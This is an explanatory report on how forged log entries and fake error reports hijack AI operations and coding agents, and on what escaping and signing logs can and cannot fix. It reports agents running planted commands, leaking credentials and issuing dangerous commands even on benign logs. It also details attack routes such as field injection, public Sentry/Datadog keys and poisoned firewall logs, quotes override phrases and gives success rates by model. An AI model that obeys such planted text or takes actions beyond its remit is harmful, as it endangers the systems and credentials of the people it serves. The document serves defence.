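# Signed and Tamper-Evident Logs as Protection Against Forged Error Messages Given to AI Agents

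## What is telemetry, and why would an AI agent act on a false error message?

Telemetry is the information a running computer system produces about itself, including logs, metrics, traces, error reports and alerts. Engineers read it to find out why a website is slow or why a payment failed. They increasingly have AI agents read it for them. These agents are language models with tools that let them fetch data, run commands, change configurations and edit code. This gives outsiders a new reason to write false error messages, because an agent may act on a strange log line that a person might ignore. The agent may try to repair a fault that does not exist, and the "repair" may be what the attacker wanted.

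Signed and tamper-evident logs are an obvious candidate for protection against forged error messages, and they are much older than AI agents. Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable, and signed entries let a reader check which system produced them. Whether this helps an agent depends on how the agent works, how the false text reaches it and what a signature proves.

### Logs, metrics, traces and error reports

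Telemetry is usually divided into logs, metrics and traces, as in the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives applications a common way to emit all three. A log is a sequence of timestamped messages about single events. One entry might record that at 12:45 an application stopped trying to connect to its database after three attempts. A metric summarizes many measurements over a period of time as one number, such as the percentage of requests in the last five minutes that ended in an error. A trace follows one request through every service that handles it. If a customer's order takes three seconds, the trace may show that the gateway and the order service took a few milliseconds each and the database took the rest.

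An application sends an error report to a monitoring service when something in its code fails. The report usually includes the type of error, its place in the code and some of the circumstances. For example, it might record that the checkout page crashed at line 212 because the delivery address was empty. Monitoring tools watch the other data and send someone an alert when a rule applies, such as when a site returns too many "page not found" errors within a few minutes.

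Much of this material contains text from outside the system. Web applications commonly record the address a visitor requested and the identification string the visitor's browser sent, and OpenTelemetry has standard trace fields for both. Structured logs, whose fields have fixed names, types and meanings, can also contain outside text. OpenTelemetry's *Logs* recommends them over free text that software must parse with custom rules. The fixed structure makes it easy to find the username in an entry, but it does not restrict what somebody can type as a username.

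The usual readers of telemetry are site reliability engineers and DevOps engineers, who keep online services running, and developers who look up failures in their own code. In *AIOpsLab*, a test environment for operations agents, Chen, Shetty and colleagues divide incident work into detection, triage, diagnosis of the root cause, and mitigation. They describe engineers who have more data than they can read and little time to read it, and they cite an Amazon outage that cost an estimated $100 million in one hour. Losses on that scale help explain why companies want software that reads telemetry and acts on it within minutes.

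### How an agent gets from an alert to a repair

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues reduce the work of an operations agent to three steps. ("AIOps" is the industry's name for AI in IT operations.) First, an alert usually activates the agent, though a support ticket or a message in a chat channel can too. The agent then investigates over several rounds, querying monitoring tools for telemetry related to the alert and checking the state of the system. Once it has a diagnosis, it reports its findings and proposes a remedy. A human operator may carry out the remedy, or the agent or a second agent may do so through a command line.

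In AIOpsLab, Chen and colleagues give agents one function that fetches a service's logs, others that fetch metrics and traces, and one that runs shell commands. The same agent can therefore read error messages and run commands on the system.

A coding agent goes through much the same cycle, except that a developer often starts it with a request, such as to fix the past week's most frequent errors. The agent fetches the error reports, often through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that connects agents to an outside service. It reads the reports alongside the source code, decides what went wrong, and edits files or runs commands on the developer's machine.

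AWS, Amazon's cloud division, already sells an agent that starts investigating when an alert or support ticket comes in, compares telemetry with code and recent deployments, and writes a plan for resolving the incident. It can also write instructions for a second agent to implement, such as code changes, so a mistaken diagnosis can reach the second agent as instructions to carry out. The product became generally available on 31 March 2026 as AWS DevOps Agent and is now called AWS Ops Agent. AWS says that one customer, Property Finder, takes 14 minutes to go from an alert to a diagnosis, a ticket, a call to the engineer on duty and a proposed code change.

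How much a human sees before an agent makes a repair depends on the agent's settings. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two modes for its Azure SRE Agent. In review mode, the agent proposes an action on the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, but new incident response plans use autonomous mode by default. The stakes can be high in either mode because, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the agent can run any Azure command-line action it has permission to run.

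Approval is a weaker check than it sounds, because the administrator may not see the evidence behind the diagnosis. Microsoft's sample request gives only a one-sentence diagnosis (the service is slow because memory use is high), the proposed restart and the expected downtime, so an administrator who wants to know whether the error was real has to look elsewhere. Microsoft also advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to autonomous mode. This is reasonable advice for ordinary faults, but the customer learns little from a few weeks of good diagnoses of genuine telemetry about how the agent will handle telemetry written to mislead it.

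### Why the model does not keep data and instructions apart

Indirect prompt injection means steering an agent through text in the data it reads. The attacker needs access only to something the agent will later read, not to the agent itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a list of requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

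Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor enters in a web form runs as a command in the database. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For this reason, David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be completely preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

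In Chen and colleagues' sample agent for AIOpsLab, one line of code joins the agent's prompt to the latest output from the system and passes the combined string to the model. The operator's task and the error text from the log therefore reach the model as a single piece of text.

Most current models receive role tags, which label one stretch of text as coming from the user and another as the output of a tool, and developers train the models to give tool output less authority. The tags help, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models largely judge the source of a text by how it sounds. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the role of a passage from a model's internal activations, using identical passages inside different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening.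 For passages of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user input. These figures come from one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

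False error messages pose a further difficulty because they need not contain an instruction. Pasquini and colleagues planted messages in telemetry that gave plausible but wrong explanations of a fault and pointed towards a harmful remedy. An agent that accepts such an explanation is still doing the job its operator gave it, which is to use data to find the cause of a fault. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly could be fooled, since it would treat the false explanation as data.

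Pasquini and colleagues also note that earlier research on operations agents assumed that telemetry was trustworthy. That assumption made some sense when the concern was broken hardware and faulty code, but it no longer holds. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and provenance

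A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash, and with a sound function it is impractical to find two inputs that share a hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can alter both the data and the stored hash can make them match, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

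A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. Anyone who can check a MAC has the secret key and can also make one, so the tag does not prove which keyholder wrote the message.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to the definitions in NIST's *Digital signature*, it supports data integrity, authentication of the data's origin, and non-repudiation, meaning the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

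Provenance is a record of where something came from and what happened to it on the way. C2PA (2025), a coalition that writes provenance standards for images, video and documents, defines it as the facts about a piece of content's history. Its technical working group adds that a valid credential shows that the record is well-formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a trusted list, but not whether those facts are "true".

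### Integrity, origin and truth in one log entry

Suppose that an online shop has a login page, and that its web application writes this entry (the shop and the entry are invented):

```
2026-12-01T09:14:07Z level=ERROR service=web-login event=login_failed
username="login database is corrupt" reason="no such user" ip=203.0.113.24
```

A stranger opened the login page and typed a sentence into the username box. The application found no user by that name, refused the login and recorded the attempt. The application worked as intended, and nobody broke into anything.

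Integrity means that the entry has not changed since the application wrote it. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for internet engineers, defines data integrity narrowly. The term covers whether the values have stayed constant, but not the information they represent or the trustworthiness of their source, for which the glossary has separate terms. An integrity service can detect and report a change but cannot prevent it.

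Origin means that a known key holder produced the entry. If the shop's application signs what it writes, anyone with the public key can confirm that the entry came from a holder of the application's private key. The signature covers the whole entry, including the username, but it identifies only the application and doesn't confirm who was using it.

It is harder to judge whether the entry is true, because it contains two claims. The application correctly recorded that someone failed to log in under a certain name at 09:14. But the name itself reads as a report that the login database is corrupt, which is false and did not originate with the application. An engineer would probably see at a glance that the sentence is in the wrong place. An agent receives it as part of the same stream of text, under the label "ERROR", perhaps while investigating complaints from customers who cannot log in.

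A message can also have some of the three properties without the others. If the server's clock is an hour slow, a correctly signed and unaltered entry will give the wrong time, even with no attacker involved. An anonymous message that the shop is down may be true, even though nobody can establish who sent it.

The term "integrity" can be misleading here. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, called the work of Pasquini and colleagues an "input integrity attack", which is apt if integrity means that the input can be relied on. But the shop's entry still has data integrity in Shirey's narrower sense, because every character is as the application wrote it. A signature over the entry would verify.

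An agent that fetched this entry could check its signature before reading further, and the check would succeed. Can the agent decide whether to believe an entry by verifying where it came from?

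## How do attackers get false error messages in front of agents, and how often do agents obey?

How much an agent learns by verifying a log entry depends on how the false text got there. Attackers have four routes, three of which need no more access than a website visitor has. In published tests, agents adopted the attacker's "fix" between 0% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model, the wording and the agent's instructions.

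### Four routes and the access each requires

In format-breaking forgery, an attacker submits input that contains line breaks or other delimiters. If the online shop from the earlier example copies this input straight into its log, one failed login can look like two entries, and the attacker chooses what the second one contains. The attacker needs access only to a form or an address that accepts input, but the attack fails if the application is well written and neutralizes these characters before it writes the entry.

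Field injection requires the same access but doesn't depend on a flaw. The attacker's text sits inside a correctly formed entry, as in the shop example, where the username field contained a sentence about a corrupt login database. Any application that logs visitors' input is vulnerable, and engineers want that input in the log because it often explains the failure.

In open-intake submission, an attacker bypasses the application and sends a monitoring service a report of an error that never happened. Services such as Sentry and Datadog collect error reports from web pages running in visitors' browsers. A page needs a key to send these reports, so the key has to be in the page's code, where anyone can copy it.

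Record tampering covers changing, deleting, reordering or spoofing log entries in transit or in storage. The attacker needs access inside the system, such as control of a server that writes or stores the logs. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work by Molina-Markham and colleagues and by Burbano and colleagues, who showed that manipulated telemetry could mislead automated network-defense software. Both teams assumed an attacker who had already broken into part of the system, whereas Pasquini and colleagues assume an outsider who can only use the public website.

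| Route | What the attacker needs | What the agent then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Format-breaking forgery | A way to send input to an application that logs it without neutralizing delimiters | Attacker text that looks like a separate entry |
| Field injection | A way to send input to an application that logs it | A genuine entry with attacker text in one field |
| Open-intake submission | A public key, usually copied from a web page | A well-formed report of an invented event |
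| Record tampering | Control of a machine or connection that handles the logs | A record with altered, missing or added entries |

### Failed and blocked requests

To use field injection, an attacker has to find out which inputs end up in the logs. Pasquini and colleagues automated the search with a tool called AIOpsDoom, which needs no prior knowledge of the target. It first browses the site and lists the pages and forms that accept input. It then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in almost every field it can alter, including form fields, cookies, the web address and the browser identification string. The requests are meant to cause errors, because applications usually log a failed operation together with the input that caused it. Requesting a nonexistent page is often enough. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the planted text.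 Some came from attempts to follow a nonexistent user, which the application recorded along with the supposed username.

The failing requests that plant the false message can also trigger the agent's investigation. In the main experiments, more than 100 errors within 60 seconds raised an alert and activated the agent.

In one run that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent checked several metrics and then fetched the web server's log. In place of a username, the log contained text saying that outdated encryption support had caused the errors and recommending an upgrade from a software source the attacker had chosen. The agent accepted the explanation and proposed the upgrade. It also added the exact version of the server software, which it had looked up itself rather than taken from the attacker's text. An administrator reviewing the proposal would have seen a correct technical detail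 supporting a false diagnosis.

A firewall can block a request and still log its text. In August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference, researchers from the startup Tenet Security demonstrated an attack they call GhostJacking. One of its targets was Cloudflare's web firewall. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker puts the planted text in the browser identification string of a request that the firewall will refuse. The firewall blocks the request but, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, logs it word for word.

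The planted text imitates the output of a security scanner that has found a problem with the company's domain settings. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the event, the agent tries to fix the settings and instead redirects the company's web and email traffic to the attacker. The firewall correctly blocks the attacker's request, but its record of the request delivers the planted text to the agent. The agent can do this damage because it has permission both to read the firewall's events and to change the domain settings.

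### Reports that anyone can submit

Tenet Security had demonstrated open-intake submission two months earlier in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). In this attack, called "Agentjacking", the attacker sends an invented error report to Sentry, a service developers use to track errors in their software. The attacker copies the target's Data Source Name (DSN), Sentry's name for the public key, from the target's website code. Sentry's documentation describes the DSN as safe to publish because it lets the holder send reports but not read them.

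Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes the rest of the attack. The false report contains formatting marks, which the Sentry MCP server passes on to the agent, so the result looks just like Sentry's own layout, including advice on how to resolve the error. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the report and runs the recommended command with all the developer's permissions. In Tenet's demonstration, the command ran a software package the attacker controlled, which exposed cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials to the attacker.

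Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, which Forkast relays, Sentry acknowledged the findings the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry added a filter that blocks one string, but this offers little protection because an attacker can change the wording. Sentry has a point about the underlying cause, since a page running in a visitor's browser must be able to report its own crash, and the visitor could read any secret that Sentry gave the page to authenticate its reports. Tenet places the weakness in how agents handle the output of their tools, not in any single product.

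In August, Tenet used the same method against Datadog. SC Media reports that the researchers found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on websites. They used such a key to plant a false diagnostic alert, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

Another of the August demonstrations passed the false report through a second agent, Seer, which Sentry built to analyze errors. Seer included the attacker's remedy in its analysis, so the advice really did come from Sentry's own software. The coding agent that had asked for the analysis trusted the remedy as Seer's finding and ran the attacker's code.

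### How often agents adopted the planted fix

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials of AIOpsDoom. They attacked a test social network, online shop and hotel reservation site. The agents managing these sites used either the ReAct or Flash framework and either OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to apply one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with known security holes, or weakening a configuration setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

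The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed a fix that matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. Because the agent only had to propose the fix, an administrator reviewing the proposals might still have refused some of them.

The hotel site was the hardest target. An attacker could influence only the web addresses in its traces, and the encoding that addresses require garbled the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for this site, or 11 failures in 60 runs, but their analysis of the failures counts 13, which would mean 78%. The 82% fits their other figures better. The social network had 2 failures and the shop had 5, so 11 at the hotel site would make 18 in 180 trials, an average success rate of exactly 90%.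 The success rates by model, framework and type of fix are also consistent with 18 failures. With 13 failures at the hotel site, the average would be 89%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the overall result.

The attack also worked without an alert. When agents inspected the applications on a schedule, they adopted the attacker's fix in 11 of 15 runs, even though they used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination Pasquini and colleagues had found hardest to attack.

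*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compares a wider range of models. Shah, an independent researcher, placed 42 texts, including application logs, error reports and software build output, in real Amazon cloud services. Thirty-two contained an attack and 10 were harmless. Some attacks had obvious markers such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitated routine operational messages and cited made-up runbooks (a runbook is a company's written procedure for handling incidents). Eight models then investigated using tools for running commands, and the test software intercepted every command before it could do anything. Each model received each text five times, giving 160 attack trials per model.

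The table shows how often a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word, and how often the model issued any dangerous command. It also shows the results when Shah told the models not to carry out fixes, and when the logs contained no attack.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, when told not to carry out fixes | Any dangerous command on harmless logs |
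|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight models, all except the two Claude models, also issued commands that would have run the attacker's code on the machine.

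These rates describe what happens once the text is in the log. Shah wrote whole entries directly into the log, without going through an application. One is a complete incident report with a severity level, a root cause and a remedy, which an outsider who controls only a username would find hard to produce. The agents could also run any command, and Shah notes that companies may give theirs fewer permissions.

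Tenet's success rates are similarly high, but the figures are its own and it sells protection against misbehaving agents. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives an 85% success rate in controlled tests on the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also says more than 100 agents acted on its injected errors, including some at Fortune 500 companies.

Its count of 2,388 exposed organizations is only a count of those with a public Sentry key that accepts invented reports. The attack also requires someone at the organization to have an agent that reads Sentry and can run commands, which the count does not measure.

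The figures for GhostJacking need similar care because news reports differ on what they measure. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. SecurityWeek gives a similar figure for the share of Fortune 500 companies that use Cloudflare or Datadog, whether or not they are vulnerable. According to SC Media, Tenet found 48 organizations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

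### Why a false diagnosis works where an open command fails

The messages that Pasquini and colleagues planted first offer a plausible cause for the errors the agent is investigating, then recommend a fix that would make sense if that were the cause. The attacker can make the explanation fit because the attacker also produced the errors. For example, if the failing requests were for missing pages, the message explains why pages are missing.

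To test how much the false diagnoses mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced them with ten standard prompt injections from public sources, such as demands to ignore all previous instructions or to play a character without ethical limits. They kept the harmful fix and used the setup that had been easiest to attack, GPT-4o with the social network. None worked in any run. The agent recognized an attack and proposed countermeasures in just over half the runs, and it ignored the text in most of the rest.

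These texts were crude, and some had nothing to do with servers (one was a customer's complaint about a late order). Their failure doesn't show that agents resist explicit commands in general. Many of Shah's attacks were explicit commands too, but they had an operational pretext. In five trials of each, GPT-4o always resisted one obvious attack and always obeyed one that cited an invented procedure number. Devstral 2 issued a planted command to change access permissions, and explained that "the resolution is documented in the logs". The successful messages all read like something an engineer might have written about the fault.

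This also makes them hard to filter. Pasquini and colleagues ran three prompt-injection classifiers on every line their agents read. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every planted message, and DataSentinel, from an academic team, caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Prompt Shields caught 1 of the 32 attacks, an open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught 1, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool output.

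The filters did catch Shah's attacks when he removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error levels seem to make a command look routine to both classifiers and agents. Shah reported the Model Armor result to Google, which replied that its vulnerability reward program doesn't cover bypasses of its AI guardrails.

### Do error messages persuade agents more than ordinary tool output?

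Agents may be more likely to follow an instruction in an error message than in other text, since they are supposed to act on errors. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this idea on four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The attacker controls a code-search tool that the agent uses, so the false error comes from the tool itself and not from a log. The tool's reply contains an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address. In the error version, the tool reports that a login has expired and presents the email as a step required before retrying. In the comparison version, the search succeeds and a similar instruction appears alongside the results.

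Patel and Pai report that models obeyed the original error message 50% of the time and the ordinary output 16.7% of the time, and they conclude that errors carry an "implicit authority". The evidence for this is thin because they used only one original error message and three comparison texts. The 50% means that two of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, obeyed a single message. GPT-5.5 refused both the error and the ordinary output. Qwen3-Coder never obeyed the error but obeyed the ordinary output 67% of the time.

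The wording also differed. The error presented the email as necessary for the search to work, whereas the comparison text that Patel and Pai print as an example is only a request to send the results "for indexing". The models may have responded to the better pretext rather than the error format.

Patel and Pai then altered the error message repeatedly, keeping the most successful versions and changing them again, until they had about 40 versions per model. Every model obeyed some of them. Across all versions, the obedience rate was 67% for GLM-5.1, 65% for Qwen3-Coder, 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% for GPT-5.5. These rates still can't be fairly compared with those for ordinary output, because Patel and Pai did not refine the comparison texts in the same way. The only change that worked on all four models was putting the instruction in the middle of the message, between the explanation of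 the error and a harmless closing sentence. Greater urgency and official-looking policy numbers helped less.

A smaller experiment gives the idea somewhat better support. Patel and Pai kept the conversation the same, varied whether the planted text came as a structured error, and read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a required step of the procedure in 53% of the runs with a structured error and in none of the others. But this model had only 15 runs of each kind, and Patel and Pai call a separate "corrective reasoning mode" speculative. Agents plausibly trust error messages more than other tool output, but the evidence for the threefold difference is too weak to rely on.

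Patel and Pai also tried the messages on two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI (with Gemini 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5). Neither obeyed, and both identified the instruction as an attempt to steal data. Patel and Pai attribute this partly to the products' instruction files and approval rules, and partly to both products having another way to search the code, so the broken tool did not block them.

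Tenet, however, counts Codex among the agents that it hijacked with false Sentry reports, though the tasks were quite different. In their message, Patel and Pai asked an agent that was searching code to email a list of files to a stranger, whereas Tenet offered a fix to an agent whose user had just asked for one.

### Instructions not to act, and harmless logs

Shah's simplest countermeasure was to tell the models to investigate and report but not fix anything. Seven of the eight models then issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 still issued it in 30%.

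Tenet had less success with telling agents to ignore untrusted data. According to The Next Web, coding agents ran the attacker's code even when given that instruction. This is probably because an agent can obey a ban on fixes without judging what it reads, but it must recognize untrusted data before it can ignore it, and Tenet had made its reports look like Sentry's own advice. However, a ban on fixes makes an agent less useful to a company that bought it to fix things.

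An agent can recognize an attack and still issue a dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the injection in 115 of its 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but it tried some other dangerous command in 31 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro once noticed that a planted command was suspicious, removed the address it would have sent data to, and issued the rest. The test software intercepted the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

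Some models also issued dangerous commands on the harmless logs, which contained realistic errors but no attack. Some of these logs were reports of resolved incidents that listed the commands engineers had already run. Llama 3.3 issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Opus's rate was slightly higher than its 15.6% on the logs with attacks, so some of its dangerous commands in the attack trials probably had little to do with the attacker. Sonnet 4.6 issued none on the harmless logs, which makes it more likely that the planted text prompted the ones it issued in the attack trials.

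Shah classified commands as dangerous by matching them against patterns he had not validated, so some of those commands may have been reasonable repairs. Still, an agent that repeats last month's repair because it found the command in a log can do damage even when every log entry is genuine and accurate.

### Newer models

Most of the highest rates come from older models. Pasquini and colleagues attacked a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so their 90% is not an estimate for agents in use at the end of 2026. The attack worked 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 84% on the newer GPT-4.1. In Shah's tests of April 2026, the two Claude 4.6 models obeyed far less often than GPT-4o. In Patel and Pai's tests, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted about three quarters of the error messages, but GLM-5.1, released the same month as GPT-5.5, obeyed two thirds of them.

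Low rates on a fixed set of messages can understate the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of Shah's planted commands in 160 trials. SC Media reports that when Tenet attacked Claude Code running the same model with a poisoned firewall log, it succeeded 90% of the time. The agents and tasks differed, and Tenet's figure is self-reported, but the attackers' methods may also explain part of the gap. Shah wrote his messages once and gave the same ones to every model. An attacker can keep rewriting a message until it works, and SecurityWeek describes a laboratory test in which Tenet had one AI agent do this to another. The attacking agent learned more from each refusal about what wording the target would accept, until the target ran the attack.

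## What is log forging (CWE-117), and what does escaping the input fix?

Log forging is the usual name for format-breaking forgery, in which an attacker's input makes one log entry look like two. The standard remedy is to escape the input, which means rewriting line breaks and other special characters as harmless visible text. Escaping works well when a program separates the entries by fixed rules, but less well when a language model reads the log, because the model may still treat part of one entry as a new one.

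### The weakness and the recommended fixes

The standard definition of log forging is entry 117 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The entry, called "Improper Output Neutralization for Logs" (until 2008, "Log Forging"), applies to software that builds a log message from outside input and fails to neutralize the special elements in that input when it writes the message. A special element is a character that readers of the log treat as structure rather than content, most often a line break.

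MITRE files CWE-117 under CWE-116, a broader weakness that covers any failure to encode or escape output. It also links CWE-117 to CWE-93, the failure to neutralize line breaks in input when a program uses line breaks to separate lines or records. This failure can lead to log forging, as in an example from MITRE's *CWE-93* where an application logs a customer's street address without checking it for line breaks. CWE-117 and CWE-93 only partly overlap, because an attacker can also use line breaks to forge parts of a web server's reply, and can forge parts of a log entry with other characters, such as quotation marks.

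The mildest consequence MITRE lists is that an attacker adds false entries to the log. Forged logs can hide an attacker's actions, distort statistics or implicate somebody else. If software processes the log automatically, an attacker may also make the file unreadable or insert commands that exploit a vulnerability in that software. That last case comes closest to an attack on an agent, but it requires a bug in the log reader, whereas a planted message may mislead an agent that has no bug anyone can patch.

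MITRE recommends accepting only input that fits a strict specification, because a list of forbidden inputs will probably miss something. It also recommends specifying an output encoding that the log's reader can handle. If the writer and reader use different encodings, they may treat different characters as special. A program should also decode input fully before checking it, and decode it only once. Otherwise, an encoded line break could pass the check and be decoded into a real one afterwards.

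OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, uses the same example as MITRE on its page *Log Injection*. In the example, an application expects a number, and when it receives something else, it logs "Failed to parse val = " followed by the input. The input "twenty-one" produces a harmless entry. But if an attacker adds encoded line breaks and text formatted like a log entry, the log also falsely records that a user logged out.

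### One failed login in three formats

Suppose that the online shop's login page writes short log lines that end with the username. An attacker submits the word "guest", a line break and an invented second line as a username. (A browser's username box doesn't accept line breaks, but an attacker can send the request without a browser.) If the application copies the input unchanged, the log contains this:

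```
09:14:07 ERROR login failed user=guest
09:14:07 INFO login succeeded user=admin
```

The only real event was a failed login, but the log also appears to record a successful login by the administrator, and nothing in the text marks that line as false. The line would mislead an engineer, and a monitoring rule that counts logins would include it.

Escaping turns the line break into two visible characters, a backslash and the letter n:

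```
09:14:07 ERROR login failed user=guest\n09:14:07 INFO login succeeded user=admin
```

Once the application escapes the line break as `\n`, software that separates entries at line breaks finds a single failed login with an odd username. The application should also escape backslashes, usually by doubling them, so that a reader can distinguish an escaped line break from a backslash and an n that a visitor typed.

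The application could also write the event in JSON, a common format for structured data:

```
{"time":"09:14:07","level":"ERROR","event":"login_failed","user":"guest\n09:14:07 INFO login succeeded user=admin"}
```

JSON does not allow a raw line break inside a text value, so a standard JSON library escapes it automatically. The library also escapes quotation marks, which could otherwise end the value early. A program that parses this record gets four fields. The event is a failed login, and the claim about the administrator is just part of the username, so a search for successful logins will not find it. The application has to use such a library, because if a programmer builds the record by joining pieces of text, a username containing a quotation mark can close its own field and add others.

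In its guide for Python programmers, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends both JSON logs and a strict check on usernames. Its sample code accepts only usernames of up to 64 characters, made up of unaccented letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. It still logs rejected usernames, in escaped form, to keep a record of the attempt. The corrected program's output therefore contains the full text of the attacker's false entry, on one line and inside quotation marks.

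A shop can set rules for usernames, but it has little control over the browser identification strings and web addresses that strangers send, so it has to rely mainly on escaping for those.

### Three fixes for one logging component

Escaping is simple in principle, but programmers can easily miss a special character. *June 2026 Security Releases* (Gascon, 2026) announced a fix for a flaw much like the one in the shop example, in Morgan, a logging component for the popular Express web framework. Morgan copied the username from a login header into the access log without neutralizing control characters, so a username with line breaks could add forged lines. The flaw affected versions 1.2.0 to 1.10.1.

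In August, Express (2026) announced a second fix because Morgan's escaping had missed three rarer Unicode characters that also mark the end of a line or paragraph. An attacker can use them to forge an entry only if the program that reads the log treats them as line endings. Many programs split text only at ordinary line breaks, but Python's built-in `splitlines()` method also splits at all three.

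A third fix followed in September. According to *CWE-117*, a list of 241 vulnerabilities of this type in the public database GCVE, the earlier fixes had missed the double quotation mark, which encloses fields in Morgan's log format. An attacker could close a field early and add fake fields to the entry without using a line break.

Each time, the missing character was one that some reader of the log treats as a delimiter. For ordinary software, Morgan's programmers could in principle list every such character, because a parser's delimiters are fixed.

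### Splitting and sealing in the right order

A signature or MAC does not repair a forged entry and can even make it more convincing. Many applications write plain text to a file, from which a separate logging service collects it, splits it into lines and seals each line with a signature or MAC. In the unescaped version of the shop's log, let A be the genuine first line and B the false second line. The service computes two seals:

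```
seal(A)     seal(B)
```

Both are valid. The attacker could not have computed B's seal without the key, but the logging service computed it for them. Anyone who checks B will correctly conclude that the service sealed the line and that nobody has changed it since.

If the application instead seals the record before anything splits it, there is one seal over the whole text:

```
seal(A + line break + B)
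```

If a program later splits this record into lines A and B, line A will not match the seal and line B will have no seal, so the check fails and warns the reader. If the record stays whole, it verifies as one failed login with a strange username.

Escaping the username before the service splits the text also works, because the service then seals only one line. But if the record is sealed before the split, the application and the service don't have to use the same rule for what ends a line. Differing rules were the problem with Morgan's Unicode characters. The record also has to stay whole after it is verified. If a tool verifies the record and then passes its raw text to an agent, the model again receives two lines. It is safer for the application to seal a JSON record and for the tool to pass on that JSON.

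An attacker can also forge the displayed result of an integrity check. GCVE lists a flaw in openssl-encrypt, an encryption package with a command that checks a USB drive for tampering. The command printed file names from the drive without neutralizing control characters in them. An attacker could therefore name a file with characters that move the cursor and erase text, making the screen show "PASSED" even though the command had detected the tampering.

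### Why a model can misread a correctly escaped record

Escaping leaves the visitor's words readable, so it does not stop field injection such as Pasquini and colleagues' planted messages, which break no format.

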